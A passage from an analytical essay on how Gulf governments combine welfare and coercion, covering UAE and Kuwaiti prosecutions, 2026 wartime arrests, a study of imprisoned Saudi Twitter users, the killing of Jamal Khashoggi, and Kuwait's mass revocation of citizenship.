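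From 2022, many of the men completed their ten-year sentences, but the authorities kept them in custody, saying they needed "counselling" for extremist views. In December 2023, while Dubai was hosting the UN climate conference, a new trial opened in Abu Dhabi with 84 defendants, most of whom had also been tried in 2013. This time they were charged with founding a terrorist organisation called the Justice and Dignity Committee. Human rights groups objected that the new charge was based on largely the same conduct.

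In July 2024 the court sentenced 43 defendants to life imprisonment and ten others to ten or fifteen years. Ahmed Mansoor received fifteen years. State media announced that five people had received fifteen-year sentences for supporting al-Islah in articles and tweets. The court dismissed the case against another 24. In 2025 the Federal Supreme Court rejected the convicted defendants' appeals, accepted the prosecution's appeal, and sentenced those 24 to life as well.

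The 2013 defendants included lawyers, judges, teachers and a member of one of the UAE's ruling families. As Emirati citizens, they were entitled to some of the most generous welfare in the world, and several had prospered under the system. They resemble the ten people in the earlier example who would settle only for a share of power. After ten years, the government evidently still thought it safer to hold them than to release them.

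### Short sentences in Oman

Omani courts punish the same kind of speech far less severely. On 22 November 2026, a court in Seeb, near Muscat, convicted Majid al-Ruhaili, a human rights lawyer, over posts he wrote while arguing with Kuwaiti users of X. The same day, it convicted Hamood al-Nofali, a social activist, for criticising the Saudi-led war in Yemen. The Gulf Centre for Human Rights' *Prison sentences issued against a human rights lawyer and social activist* (2026) lists the same three offences for both men: false news that could harm the state's prestige, material that could harm Oman's foreign interests, and material that could disrupt public order.

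Al-Ruhaili received terms of four, six and two months, with fines of up to 3,000 rials ($7,800). Al-Nofali received terms of three months and one month, with fines of up to 2,000 rials. Omani law merges sentences for several misdemeanours and applies only the heaviest, so Al-Ruhaili faces six months and Al-Nofali three. The court also closed their X accounts and ordered them to pay for two newspapers to print summaries of the rulings. These are first-instance verdicts and may not be final.

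Both men had offended, or might have offended, a neighbouring government, but neither was organising against the sultan. Welfare spending at home could not have prevented a quarrel with Kuwaitis or an opinion about Yemen, so the cases fit the idea that some coercion is independent of how much a ruler spends on his citizens.

### The wartime arrests of 2026

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and Iran launched missiles and drones at targets across the Gulf. All six Gulf governments warned residents not to share rumours or unverified information about the war, and four soon announced mass arrests. The table gives the official figures collected in Amnesty International's *Gulf States* (2026).

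| State | Arrests that the authorities announced | Foreigners among them |
|---|---|---|
| UAE | At least 375, from 3 March to 8 April | Not published |
| Qatar | 313, from 28 February to 9 March | Not published |
| Bahrain | 47, from 1 to 14 March | 6 |
| Kuwait | 33, from 1 to 30 March | 1 |
| Saudi Arabia | None | Amnesty found at least 3 arrests, all of foreigners |
| Oman | None | |

These announcements add up to 768 arrests. Amnesty's total of more than 1,000 appears to depend on Bahraini human rights groups, which counted over 303 arrests in Bahrain by 5 May. Their figure includes people the police detained after protests mourning Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader, who died in the war, so not all of the thousand were arrested for something they had posted.

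In Kuwait, the number of arrests understates what happened. A new state security court ruled on 204 defendants on three days in April and May. It sent 25 of them to prison, 23 for three years, one for five and one for ten. It acquitted some of the rest and suspended punishment for the majority. One defendant, the journalist Ahmed Shihab-Eldin, had reposted war images that international media had already published. He spent 52 days in detention before the court acquitted him on one charge and suspended punishment on two others. Kuwait then revoked his citizenship, a penalty that it and Bahrain used widely in 2026.

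Bahrain's courts were harsher. Prosecutors reported in two announcements that a court had convicted 34 people, with prison terms of up to ten years. According to *Criminalizing Truth*, the photographer Sayed Baqer al-Kamel received a ten-year sentence. The artist Mansour Yassin spent about a month in custody for a drawing of Khamenei's hand.

The governments said they were protecting national security and stopping false information. These concerns have some basis. Footage of a missile strike can show an enemy where its weapons landed, and Ukraine and Israel have also restricted such footage in wartime. Some of the material was fake, including AI-generated video of attacks that never happened. Abu Dhabi's police arrested 109 people over images and claims that they said could "incite public opinion and spread rumors".

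Amnesty accepts that a government may act against misinformation and limit some rights during a war, but says each restriction must be clear in law, necessary and proportionate. It says blanket bans on sharing information fail this test. It also accuses the governments of trying to protect their "glossy image as safe havens". The security argument is weakest for people like Yassin, because a drawing of a dead man's hand does not help an enemy choose or hit a target. Security also does not explain the arrest of people who only reposted pictures that were already public and therefore visible to the Iranian armed forces.

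Governments also asked technology companies to hide posts. In March the UAE asked Meta to restrict 18 Facebook and Instagram accounts, and Meta complied even though it found no breach of its rules. Saudi Arabia asked it to restrict 144 accounts and pages, on grounds that included political satire. These requests may partly explain why Saudi Arabia announced no arrests, although it had also spent years showing its citizens that they could be punished for what they posted.

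*Exploiting the Wartime Context* (2026), from the Gulf Centre for Human Rights, concludes that governments used the conflict to stifle free expression completely. The speed of the arrests supports part of this, because the police relied mostly on laws that had been in place for years. But the war also increased the danger to the rulers from Iran, and possibly from citizens who sympathised with it. Arrests would therefore have risen whether welfare and coercion were substitutes, complements or independent, so the crackdown doesn't show which they are.

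### Foreigners and phone checks

Where governments published a breakdown of the wartime arrests, most of those arrested were citizens. Foreigners, who receive little state welfare, made up 1 of the 33 people arrested in Kuwait and 6 of the 47 in Bahrain, although they are 68% and 53% of the two populations. Access to state benefits did not protect these citizens from arrest.

The UAE and Qatar account for 688 of the 768 announced arrests, but the share of foreigners among those arrested there is unknown. Officials said only that the people came from various countries, and reports from the UAE mentioned dozens of Britons. If police in the two countries had arrested people in proportion to the population, about nine in ten would have been foreigners, though the true share could be lower or higher. Many Kuwaiti and Bahraini cases concerned sympathy with Iran, which citizens with religious ties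 to Iran may be more likely to express. In the UAE and Qatar, the usual accusation was filming or sharing videos, which any resident with a phone might do.

Police in the UAE also went door to door inspecting phones in areas that drones had hit, according to reports that Amnesty cites. Amnesty also describes a worker in Saudi Arabia who photographed the damage after a strike on a petrochemical complex and shared the pictures, then became afraid and deleted them. Officials searched his and his colleagues' phones as they left the dormitory, to check that nobody had passed anything on. Human Rights Watch's *Gulf States* (2026) reports that all six governments tightened restrictions on expression and assembly during the conflict, and describes how this affected migrant workers.

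Officials can search phones by hand without spyware and without suspecting anyone in particular. They can stand at the gate of a dormitory and check hundreds of people in an evening, which would be prohibitively expensive with Pegasus. Migrant workers are easy to search because many live together in housing that their employer controls, and because anyone who refuses risks losing both their job and their right to stay in the country. The threat of deportation pressures them to comply, as the threat of losing a state salary might pressure a citizen.

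### What imprisonment did to Saudi Twitter

Governments presumably imprison online critics to silence them and frighten others. In *How Saudi Crackdowns Fail to Silence Online Dissent*, Pan and Siegel (2020) tested whether this worked. They searched news and human rights reports for well-known Saudis the state had imprisoned in connection with their online activity between 2010 and January 2017. They found 49, of whom 36 still had active Twitter accounts. The group included Sunni and Shia clerics, women's rights activists and campaigners against corruption.

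The study is known for its size, over 300 million tweets, but about three-quarters of these served only to find people who resembled the prisoners. The comparisons themselves used several smaller sets of data:

- 408,511 tweets by the 36 prisoners. To measure how prison changed them, Pan and Siegel could use only the 25 whom the state had released by January 2017.
- 32.5 million tweets in which other users in Saudi Arabia replied to the prisoners, mentioned them or passed on their posts.
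- 47.9 million tweets by a sample of about 30,000 of those users, whom the study calls engaged followers.
- 365,337 tweets by 14 peers, prominent Saudis who wrote about similar subjects but stayed out of prison.
- Records of how often people in Saudi Arabia searched for the prisoners' names on Google.

Pan and Siegel compared tweets from the month and the year before each arrest with tweets from the month and the year after it, or after release for the prisoners themselves. Because the number of tweets goes up and down anyway, they tested whether a change was unusual by picking false arrest dates at random and measuring the change around those, repeating this 10,000 times. If 100 of the 10,000 false dates produced a fall as large as the real one, a fall of that size would happen by chance about 1% of the time.

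For the study, paid Arabic speakers rated tweets as critical, neutral or supportive of the regime, its policies and Saudi society. The average rating could range from −1 (all tweets critical) to +1 (all tweets supportive).

Imprisonment made the prisoners tweet less, both in the month after release and over the following year. The average rating of their tweets about the regime rose from −0.7 in the month before arrest to +0.15 in the month after release. One liberal activist who had praised the Arab uprisings wrote after his release that Mohammed bin Salman had truly impressed him. Over the full year after release, the average was negative, though less so than before arrest. Calls for protest, which had made up around 1.5% of the prisoners' tweets, almost vanished.

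The arrests did not deter the prisoners' followers. People replied to and mentioned the prisoners about as often as before, and the prisoners' tweets averaged 60 retweets each in the year after release, compared with 13 in the year before arrest. The followers' own political tweets became more critical of the regime, its policies and society. Google searches for the prisoners' names jumped after the arrests but soon returned to their usual level. The 14 peers kept tweeting as much as before and just as critically.

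The evidence that prison silenced the prisoners is stronger than the evidence of a backlash. Some of the increases in followers' criticism were not statistically significant. The higher number of retweets is also ambiguous, because the prisoners' posts were much milder after their release. Retweets of the prisoners and replies to them also became less critical.

Pan and Siegel limited that sample of followers to people who had interacted with a prisoner both before and after the arrest. This avoided exaggerating the backlash by comparing old followers with bolder newcomers, but it also excluded anyone whom the arrest had scared into breaking off contact. About 13% of the users who engaged with the prisoners did so only before the arrest, though some of these may have lost interest. The finding therefore describes followers who kept interacting, and it is weaker evidence about everyone who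 had followed the prisoners before the arrest.

Similar doubts apply to the peers. There were only fourteen, and they may have had less to fear. Hala al-Dosari, the peer matched with three imprisoned women's rights activists, held a post at Harvard, and another peer had gone into exile. Pan and Siegel say they chose the matches to study people at risk, not as a control group for estimating cause and effect.

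### After the longer sentences

Pan and Siegel think followers kept criticising because they learned nothing new from the arrests about their own danger. The state had imprisoned a few dozen famous people, while more than 8 million accounts had interacted with them. An ordinary user could reasonably conclude that the police were interested in clerics with huge audiences and would never notice one more angry reply. Famous critics already knew they might go to prison at any time, so another arrest did not change how they judged their risk either.

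If this explanation is right, the backlash should weaken once a government starts to make examples of ordinary people. Pan and Siegel said so, and noted that Saudi repression had become less selective after 2017. The later cases closely fit this condition. Al-Shehab had about 2,600 followers, while the study looked for peers only among accounts with more than 10,000. Al-Ghamdi had fewer than ten, so a user who hears of his case can no longer assume that a tiny audience makes a post safe. Courts have since imposed sentences of up to 45 years for social media posts, according to Amnesty International.

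The finding about 2010 to 2017 is therefore a poor guide to Saudi Arabia in 2026, and the study's reasoning suggests that fear has become more effective. The limited direct evidence also suggests this. A journalist in Riyadh told Amnesty during the war, "No one speaks openly about what is happening or how they feel", though this is one person's impression from a country under missile attack. If Saudis now complain less online, long prison sentences may be only one of the reasons. Other changes since 2017 include the wave of fake pro-government accounts and social reforms, such as the end of the ban on women driving, that gave some former critics part of what they had asked for.

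If the prosecutions succeeded in silencing critics, the government would also know less about public discontent. Between 2010 and 2017, public tweets about the prisoners and private searches for their names rose and fell together, which Pan and Siegel took as a sign that people were not hiding their interest. Twitter was then a fairly reliable source of information about discontent. If people now stay silent out of fear, the crown prince has the problem that Wintrobe described, because he can learn little from a quiet platform about how many people support him. Researchers could look for this by repeating the comparison with later cases. If searches for al-Ghamdi's name jumped without a matching rise in tweets about him, that would suggest that Saudis still cared about such cases but had become afraid to say so.

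## The killing of Jamal Khashoggi

On 2 October 2018, Saudi agents killed the journalist Jamal Khashoggi inside the Saudi consulate in Istanbul, where he had gone for a document he needed to marry. He had moved to the United States a year earlier, out of reach of the Saudi police, and had given up most of what the Saudi state could offer him. The fullest public account of his death is the UN Human Rights Council's *Annex to the Report of the Special Rapporteur* (2019), by Agnès Callamard, then the council's independent expert on unlawful killings.

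### An insider who left

Khashoggi had edited the Saudi daily Al Watan and advised Prince Turki al-Faisal, a former intelligence chief, when the prince was ambassador in London and then Washington. Friends told Callamard that he had been close to the royal court for years, and some Saudi dissidents wondered whether he was an informer. Early in his career he sympathised with moderate Islamist movements, but he became more liberal after the Arab uprisings of 2011. From September 2017 he criticised Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman's policies in the Washington Post. He never publicly opposed the rule of the Al Saud family or called for a different crown prince.

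This makes his case hard to reconcile with the idea that benefits keep citizens silent. Besides the usual entitlements of a Saudi citizen, he had enjoyed prestigious jobs and access to princes, and he lost nearly all of this when he left. His wife had to divorce him, some of his children were banned from travelling, and he lost property, income and status. Many relatives and friends cut him off. In Washington he had little money and was lonely.

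But the Saudi state had withdrawn some of Khashoggi's rewards before he left the country. In 2016 the authorities banned him from writing, appearing on television and attending conferences, after he made remarks they took as criticism of Donald Trump. He also lost his column in the newspaper al-Hayat under political pressure. By 2017 he had less to lose, which weakens loyalty in Wintrobe's theory. His case is therefore better evidence that taking benefits away can turn an insider into an opponent than that a fully rewarded insider will rebel.

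Witnesses told Callamard that Saudi emissaries, including the crown prince's adviser Saud al-Qahtani, later promised Khashoggi work and a position if he came home. He refused because he feared what would happen to him there. He had seen the state arrest scholars and threaten dissidents with prison unless they praised it. The arrests had made the job offer worthless, since a ruler who can imprison anyone cannot credibly promise a critic safety. In this case coercion made co-optation less effective, the opposite of what happens when the two are complements.

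### Spyware on the people around him

Omar Abdulaziz, the exiled satirist whose phone the Saudi-linked Pegasus operator infected, lived in Montreal and was in frequent contact with Khashoggi. Citizen Lab published its findings about Abdulaziz's phone on 1 October 2018, the day before the killing. The operator could read the two men's messages. In one, Khashoggi compared the crown prince to Pac-Man: "the more victims he eats, the more he wants". CNN reported that the two men were also planning to organise volunteers against pro-government Twitter accounts, and that Khashoggi had promised $30,000. Officials who read these messages would have learned that Khashoggi, who was fairly restrained in public, was much harsher in private and was helping to pay for an organised campaign.

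Investigators later found traces of Pegasus on the phones of two women close to him:

- Hanan Elatr, an Egyptian flight attendant, married Khashoggi in an Islamic ceremony in Virginia in June 2018. Two months before the wedding, Emirati officers detained her at Dubai airport and took her phones. The Washington Post reported in 2021 that someone had used one of them during that time to open a web address that delivered Pegasus. Bill Marczak, who examined the phone, could not tell whether the installation succeeded.
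- Hatice Cengiz was the Turkish woman he planned to marry in Istanbul. Amnesty International found that Pegasus infected her phone four days after the killing, when it could have helped an operator follow the investigation but not plan the crime.

No public evidence shows that the killers needed spyware to find Khashoggi. Two sources told Callamard that Khashoggi had asked the Saudi embassy in Washington for the marriage document in August or September, and that the embassy sent him to Turkey for it. He then entered the Istanbul consulate voluntarily. Spyware may help explain why officials thought him dangerous, but their own staff could have told them where he would be.

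Abdulaziz sued NSO in Israel in December 2018, alleging that it had helped the Saudi authorities spy on Khashoggi. NSO denied this and has repeatedly said its technology had no connection with the murder. American courts dismissed a similar suit by Elatr for lack of jurisdiction, without deciding whether the denial was true.

### Four days of preparation

Khashoggi and Cengiz first went to the consulate on 28 September, without an appointment. He left his phones with her and spent about 45 minutes inside. The staff treated him well and told him to come back on 2 October.

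Before Khashoggi's flight to London took off that afternoon, a security attaché at the consulate discussed his visit by phone with Maher Mutreb, an intelligence officer who worked for al-Qahtani. The attaché said there was nothing official, but that Khashoggi was known to be "one of the people sought". That evening the consul general told a member of his staff to go to Riyadh for urgent "training" that nobody must know about.

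Two of the consulate's attachés flew to Riyadh on 29 September. They returned on 1 October with three members of what became a fifteen-man team. The same day, another attaché drove to a forest outside Istanbul. Nine more members, including Mutreb and the forensic doctor Salah Tubaigy, landed at 3:30 the next morning in a private jet with diplomatic clearance. The consul general told non-Saudi staff to stay away or leave by noon, and told others to remain in their offices.

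Callamard inferred from the speed of the preparations that the core of the team already existed and was waiting for an order. This is plausible, because few governments could recruit such a team from nothing in four days, but she had no document showing when the team was formed.

### 2 October 2018

A Saudi team swept the consulate for bugs on 27 September, according to Turkish intelligence, but the Turks obtained recordings of conversations there from the following day. At 13:02 on 2 October, Mutreb asked Tubaigy whether a torso would fit in a bag. Tubaigy said it was too heavy and explained how he would separate the joints. He also worried that his manager did not know what he was doing. Mutreb then asked whether "the sacrificial animal" had arrived.

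Khashoggi entered at 13:15. The men took him upstairs and told him that Interpol wanted him and that they were taking him back to Saudi Arabia. He replied that there was no case against him. They ordered him to send his son a message, and he refused. At 13:33 he asked whether they were going to drug him, and one of them answered, "We will anesthetize you." Sounds of a struggle followed. Intelligence officers who assessed the recording thought the men might have injected him with a sedative and suffocated him with a plastic bag.

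At about 15:00, cameras filmed two vehicles leaving for the consul general's residence, where three men carried in bags and at least one suitcase. An hour later Mustafa al-Madani, a member of the team, left the consulate by the back door in what looked like Khashoggi's clothes. He went to the Blue Mosque, changed, and threw away a bag. All fifteen men had left Turkey by early the next morning. Khashoggi's remains have never been found.

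Flight records and street cameras confirm the flights and movements. The evidence for what happened inside the consulate is weaker. Turkish intelligence played Callamard 45 minutes of audio out of at least seven hours and would not let her copy or authenticate it. She reconstructed the last part from memory because her hosts had forbidden notes. Turkish analysts heard a saw at 13:39, but she could not identify the sound herself.

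### The changing Saudi accounts

Saudi officials first denied that Khashoggi was dead, then gave several incompatible explanations of how he died. Callamard's report contains the following versions.

| Date | Saudi account |
|---|---|
| 3 October 2018 | Khashoggi left the consulate shortly after his visit |
| 5 October | The crown prince says he left, and invites Turkey to search the building |
| 6 October | The consul general shows reporters round and says the cameras recorded nothing |
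| 19–20 October | He died in a fistfight with men who were trying to persuade him to return |
| 21 October | The foreign minister calls it a "rogue operation" |
| 25 October | Prosecutors call the killing premeditated, citing Turkish information |
| 15 November | The team's chief negotiator decided on the spot to kill him if persuasion failed, and the men gave him an overdose |
| 31 January 2019 | Three defendants tell the court that they covered his mouth to stop him screaming and killed him by accident |

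An impostor was used to support the first version, so at least some officials had prepared that story before anyone investigated. Some of the later changes could reflect what investigators learned. But the last version conflicts with the recording, on which Callamard heard no scream, no surprise at Khashoggi's death and no attempt to revive him.

Saudi Arabia also delayed the Turkish search. The Vienna Convention on Consular Relations required Turkish police to get permission to enter the consulate, and they got in only on 15 October. A commercial cleaning crew had arrived that morning. The Turkish investigators used luminol, a chemical that glows on contact with traces of blood, and saw fewer reactions than they would expect in an ordinary room. Callamard found credible evidence that someone had cleaned the scene thoroughly, "even forensically".

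### Who was responsible

Callamard held the Saudi state responsible for an extrajudicial killing, regardless of who ordered it. The killers were officials who used a consulate, government vehicles and diplomatic clearance. Under international law, a state is responsible for such acts even if its agents exceed their instructions, so the "rogue operation" explanation would not clear Saudi Arabia even if it were true.

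She considered four possibilities: a planned murder, a kidnapping with murder as the fallback, an accident during a kidnapping, and a decision to kill made by the team on the spot. She judged the first two the most credible, because the plan included a man to impersonate the victim and a doctor who could cut up a body. The evidence does not settle which of the two happened. The men demanded that Khashoggi text his son and talked of taking him home, which would fit either an attempted kidnapping or a trick to delay the search for him after a murder they had already decided on.

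Callamard reached a narrower conclusion about the crown prince. She found credible evidence that justified investigating whether he was criminally responsible, but said expressly that she was not finding him guilty. Every expert she consulted thought it inconceivable that an operation of this size could go ahead without him knowing at least that some criminal mission against Khashoggi was under way. They inferred this from how Saudi Arabia works, not from any order or witness.

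The American assessment went further. ODNI's *Assessing the Saudi Government's Role in the Killing of Jamal Khashoggi* (2021) comes from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies. It concluded that the crown prince "approved an operation in Istanbul, Turkey to capture or kill" Khashoggi, on these grounds:

- He had controlled decision-making in the kingdom, and had absolute control of its security and intelligence organisations, since 2017.
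- Al-Qahtani, whose media centre employed or had links with some of the team, had said publicly that he made no decisions without the crown prince's approval.
- Seven of the fifteen men belonged to the Rapid Intervention Force, a bodyguard unit that answers only to the crown prince.
- The crown prince saw Khashoggi as a threat and supported violence, if necessary, to silence him.

ODNI said it did not know how far in advance Saudi officials had decided to harm Khashoggi. It had high confidence that eighteen named men took part in the killing or shared responsibility for it, but could not say whether they knew beforehand that he would die.

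The bodyguards are the strongest of these grounds, since a rogue official would have had great difficulty using seven of them without the crown prince noticing. ODNI also argues that his aides probably feared being dismissed or arrested for failing at a task, and so were unlikely to act without his consent. This is less conclusive, because aides who feared failure might also have killed Khashoggi without an order if they could not bring him home. The published grounds are better evidence that the crown prince approved a violent operation than that he specifically ordered a killing. The agencies may have had better secret evidence, but readers outside government cannot assess it.

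The crown prince denies ordering the killing but has acknowledged that it happened "under my watch", as The Express Tribune (2026) reported. The Saudi prosecutor hired the security firm Kroll to examine WhatsApp messages between the crown prince and al-Qahtani on 2 and 3 October 2018, and concluded that none concerned Khashoggi. This gives the denial only limited support, because the review covered one app on one phone and Saudi Arabia has not published it.

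### The Saudi trial and the money for his children

Eleven men went on trial behind closed doors in Riyadh in January 2019. Diplomats from Turkey and the five permanent members of the UN Security Council could attend if they agreed not to disclose what they heard. Several defendants argued that they were state employees who could not refuse orders. Ahmed Asiri, a former deputy intelligence chief, said he had told the team to persuade Khashoggi to return and had never authorised force. Prosecutors did not charge al-Qahtani, although by their own account he had briefed the negotiators and told them that Khashoggi was a threat to national security.

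In December 2019 the court sentenced five men to death and three to prison, and acquitted three, including Asiri. Saudi law allows a victim's heirs to spare a murderer's life. Khashoggi's sons announced in May 2020 that they forgave the killers, and in September the court replaced the death sentences with 20-year prison terms.

The Washington Post reported in April 2019 that the Saudi state had given Khashoggi's four children houses worth up to $4 million each and monthly payments of at least $10,000. Other sources had also told Callamard of large payments to the family. Salah, the eldest son, denied that there was a settlement. He called the king and crown prince guardians of all Saudis and said their generosity was not an "admission of guilt".

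The payments may have been compensation, and accepting them does not prove that the family pardoned the killers in exchange for money. But Salah lived in Saudi Arabia and had been under a travel ban until after his father's death. The government could reward him or stop him from leaving, so his public forgiveness is poor evidence of what he thought. It could use benefits and threats to influence Khashoggi's children, even though neither had swayed their father.

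### Courts and diplomacy abroad

The killing damaged Saudi Arabia's foreign relations at first. The United States imposed sanctions on seventeen Saudis in November 2018, Canada did the same, and Germany stopped arms sales. But President Trump kept the alliance, and said of the crown prince's knowledge of the killing, "maybe he did and maybe he didn't!" His administration also withheld the American assessment. *How America Can Deliver Justice for Jamal Khashoggi*, by Jaffer and Simon for the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that this was unlawful. The Biden administration released the assessment in February 2021. It then barred 76 Saudis from the country and imposed sanctions on the Rapid Intervention Force, but not on the crown prince.

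Turkey began trying Saudi suspects in their absence in July 2020, and the trial eventually had 26 defendants. In April 2022, when Turkey was short of foreign currency and trying to repair relations with Riyadh, a Turkish court transferred the case to Saudi Arabia. Saudi Arabia had already finished its own trial, so the transfer in practice ended the Turkish one. Three weeks after the transfer, President Erdoğan flew to Saudi Arabia to meet the king and crown prince.

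Cengiz and Democracy for the Arab World Now (DAWN), a human rights group that Khashoggi founded, had also sued the crown prince in Washington. King Salman made his son prime minister in September 2022, shortly before the US government was due to tell the court whether the crown prince had immunity. In November it said that he had immunity as a sitting head of government. Judge John Bates dismissed the case the next month. He expressed unease about the timing of the appointment but felt bound by the government's position.

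The crown prince returned to the White House on 18 November 2025, his first visit since the killing. Trump told reporters that the crown prince "knew nothing about it", contradicting the American intelligence assessment, and added that "things happen". The crown prince called the killing painful and a huge mistake. During the visit he raised Saudi Arabia's pledged investment in the United States from $600 billion to almost $1 trillion, and Trump agreed to sell Saudi Arabia F-35 fighter jets.

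The main proceeding still open is in France. DAWN and TRIAL International, a Swiss group that pursues cases over international crimes, filed a complaint there on 28 July 2022, while the crown prince was visiting, and Reporters Without Borders joined in 2023, according to TRIAL International's *Mohammed bin Salman*. On 11 May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal accepted the complaints from TRIAL and Reporters Without Borders but rejected DAWN's. A judge is now investigating torture and enforced disappearance, as Cyprus Mail's *French judge opens inquiry into Khashoggi killing* (2026) reported. The appeal court also did not rule out crimes against humanity, according to Euronews (2026).

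A French judge can question witnesses and ask other countries for evidence. Arresting the crown prince is much less likely while he is prime minister, because sitting heads of government generally have immunity from foreign criminal courts. President Macron received him in Paris on 23 August 2026, three months after the inquiry opened. Four French journalists' unions condemned the visit in SNJ-CGT's *Huit ans après l’assassinat de Jamal Khashoggi* (2026) and cited Reporters Without Borders' count of 18 journalists in prison in Saudi Arabia.

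### Other operations against exiles

Transnational repression is action by a state against its critics in other countries. Freedom House recorded 1,219 physical incidents from 2014 to 2024 (killings, assaults, abductions, detentions and unlawful deportations), committed by 48 governments in 103 countries. China was responsible for 272 of them, and no Gulf state was among the most frequent offenders. The count excludes spyware and pressure on relatives, both of which Saudi Arabia has used heavily, so it understates Gulf governments' repression abroad.

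The Saudi total is also hard to establish because an abduction may become known only if the victim's friends dare to report it. Citing American officials who had read classified intelligence reports, The New York Times reported in March 2019 that the team behind the Khashoggi killing had taken part in at least a dozen operations since 2017. Some of these forced Saudis home from other Arab countries. ODNI likewise says that the Rapid Intervention Force had already helped suppress dissidents at home and abroad on the crown prince's orders.

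Some victims had been even closer to power than Khashoggi. In early 2016 Prince Sultan bin Turki, who had criticised the government, boarded a plane in Paris that was supposed to take him to Cairo. It landed in Riyadh, and he has not appeared in public since. Saad Aljabri, a former senior intelligence official, fled to Canada. He alleges in a lawsuit that Saudi Arabia sent a team to kill him there less than two weeks after Khashoggi's death, and that Canadian border officers turned the team back. The crown prince denies the allegation, and no court has ruled on whether it is true.

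The UAE has also pursued critics abroad. In January 2025 Lebanon handed it Abdulrahman al-Qaradawi, an Egyptian-Turkish poet who had insulted Gulf governments in a video he filmed in Syria. He had never been an Emirati citizen or received Emirati welfare, so his case cannot be explained by welfare failing to secure his loyalty.

### Rogue operation or regular policy

Some evidence supports the view that the killing was a failure of control. It was reckless to murder a Washington Post columnist in a consulate where Turkey could listen in, while his fiancée waited outside. Khashoggi believed that Saudi Arabia valued its relations with Turkey too highly to harm him there. No Gulf government is known to have killed a prominent exile in this way since. An anonymous Saudi official also showed Reuters intelligence documents that seemed to describe a programme for bringing dissidents home, which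 would mean the usual aim was to return them alive.

The programme of abducting exiles is also evidence of a policy. According to the Saudi prosecutor, Asiri ordered the team to bring Khashoggi back by persuasion and, if that failed, by force. The earlier abductions had the same aim, and the team included bodyguards with experience of such work. A month before the killing, two men assaulted Ghanem Al-Masarir in London, an attack for which an English judge later held Saudi Arabia responsible. The most likely explanation is that officials captured exiles as a regular policy and were prepared to kill them. They misjudged how much Turkey would find out and publish, but they had not lost control of the men in the consulate.

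The use of offers and then force resembles the example of the hundred opponents, in which a ruler either satisfies or punishes each person, whichever is easier. Both are harder when the opponent lives abroad. A Saudi at home can accept a job without wondering whether it is safe to return, and the police can arrest him without crossing a border. An exile who distrusts the ruler may refuse even a well-paid job in the kingdom, and abducting him risks sanctions and a murder inquiry.

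Relatives who stay behind give the government an easier way to put pressure on an exile. In March 2020 the Saudi authorities detained two of Aljabri's adult children, Omar and Sarah, which they could do without flying agents abroad or getting Canada's cooperation. A court later sentenced them to nine years and six and a half years in prison. Their father says the government was holding them to force him to come home.

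## Loss of citizenship and benefits as a punishment

Fawaz Al-Kathiri criticises Kuwait's government from Britain. In early May 2026, Kuwait punished his 70-year-old father by revoking the father's citizenship. This took only a decree, whereas Saudi Arabia put Saad Aljabri's children on trial before sentencing them to years in prison. Denaturalisation, the state's removal of a person's citizenship, is a severe punishment anywhere. In the Gulf it can also mean losing a state job, a house, medical care and schooling, because all of these depend on citizenship.

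### How generosity enlarges the threat

The bigger a benefit is, the heavier the penalty of losing it, and this applies to citizenship as much as to a state job. For that to make welfare and coercion complements, five premises have to hold:

1. Citizens receive benefits that they could not easily replace as foreigners or abroad.
2. The government can take citizenship from people it chooses, and no court can stop it.
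3. People who lose citizenship also lose the benefits.
4. Critics run a higher risk of this than people who keep quiet.
5. People know about the risk and fear it enough to stay silent.

The benefits are almost certainly large. In Kuwait they include interest-free marriage loans and monthly food rations, according to The National (2025).

The threat of losing citizenship deters criticism only if critics are more likely to lose it than people who stay silent. Suppose citizenship is worth $2,000 a month more to a woman than what she could get as a foreigner. If criticising the government raises her risk of losing it from 1% to 5%, speaking out has an expected cost of 4% of $2,000, or $80 a month. If the benefits double, so does that cost. But if the state starts taking citizenship from many people for reasons unrelated to what they say, and her risk when silent rises from 1% to 4%, the expected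 cost of speaking out falls to $20 a month.

Losing citizenship is a serious threat even without generous benefits, because it can take away a person's right to live in their own country. Nicaragua, one of the poorest countries in the Americas, stripped more than 300 opponents of their nationality and that right in February 2023.

### Kuwait's review of citizenship

Kuwait's campaign began in March 2024, shortly before the emir suspended parliament. By 15 April 2026, an independent tracker had counted 71,059 people in the official gazette who had lost their citizenship, or 4.6% of all citizens, according to New Lines Magazine's *Kuwait Is Stripping Its People of Citizenship at an Unprecedented Rate*. Estimates that include wives, children and grandchildren who held nationality through them run from 250,000 to 300,000, but these are much less certain because the government publishes no such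 total. The interior minister, Fahad al-Yousef, put the number at close to 50,000 in August 2025.

On 13 April 2026 Kuwait's government amended the nationality law. Amnesty International reports that, besides fraud, the grounds for taking citizenship now include the "supreme interests of the state" and "serious evidence" that a person has promoted principles liable to undermine the economic, social or political system. The second ground could cover someone who criticises the budget. The law also classes every nationality decision as an act of sovereignty, according to Arab Times' *Kuwait Issues Major Amendments to Kuwaiti Citizenship Law Under New Decree* (2026). Kuwaiti courts have long treated such acts as outside their authority. Since May 2025 some people have been able to complain through an online portal, but the committee that hears their complaints answers to the cabinet.

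Six decrees followed on 26 April, covering 1,266 people and their dependants. Only 20 of the 1,266 lost their citizenship under the article on forgery, according to Arab Times' *Kuwait Issues 6 Decrees Revoking Citizenship from 1,266, Including Dependents* (2026). Another 2,192 people lost their citizenship in June, and the gazette again gave no specific legal grounds, according to The National's *Kuwait revokes citizenship of more than 2000 people in latest crackdown* (2026). The campaign was still under way on 6 December, when Arab Times published *Kuwait Revokes Citizenship of 33 Individuals* (2026).

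Most of those affected had acquired Kuwaiti nationality lawfully, although officials describe the campaign as a hunt for forgers and people with a second nationality. The largest group is foreign women who had married Kuwaitis. The tracker estimated that 31,703 of them lost their citizenship in under two months, from December 2024 to February 2025. Others had received citizenship for services to the country, among them the singer Nawal al-Kuwaitiya. In one batch of 5,838 people, 128 cases involved fraud and four involved dual nationality, according to IMI Daily's *Kuwait Committee to Revoke Another 5,800 Citizenships*.

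Some citizenship records really were false, partly because of a member of the ruling family. In the 1960s and 1970s Jaber al-Ali al-Sabah, who wanted to become crown prince, registered large numbers of Bedouins as citizens by origin so that they could vote and stand for parliament. The Bedouin share of voters rose from 21% in 1963 to 45% in 1975. Citizenship was a reward for political support, and the present emir has been taking it back from some of these Bedouins' descendants.

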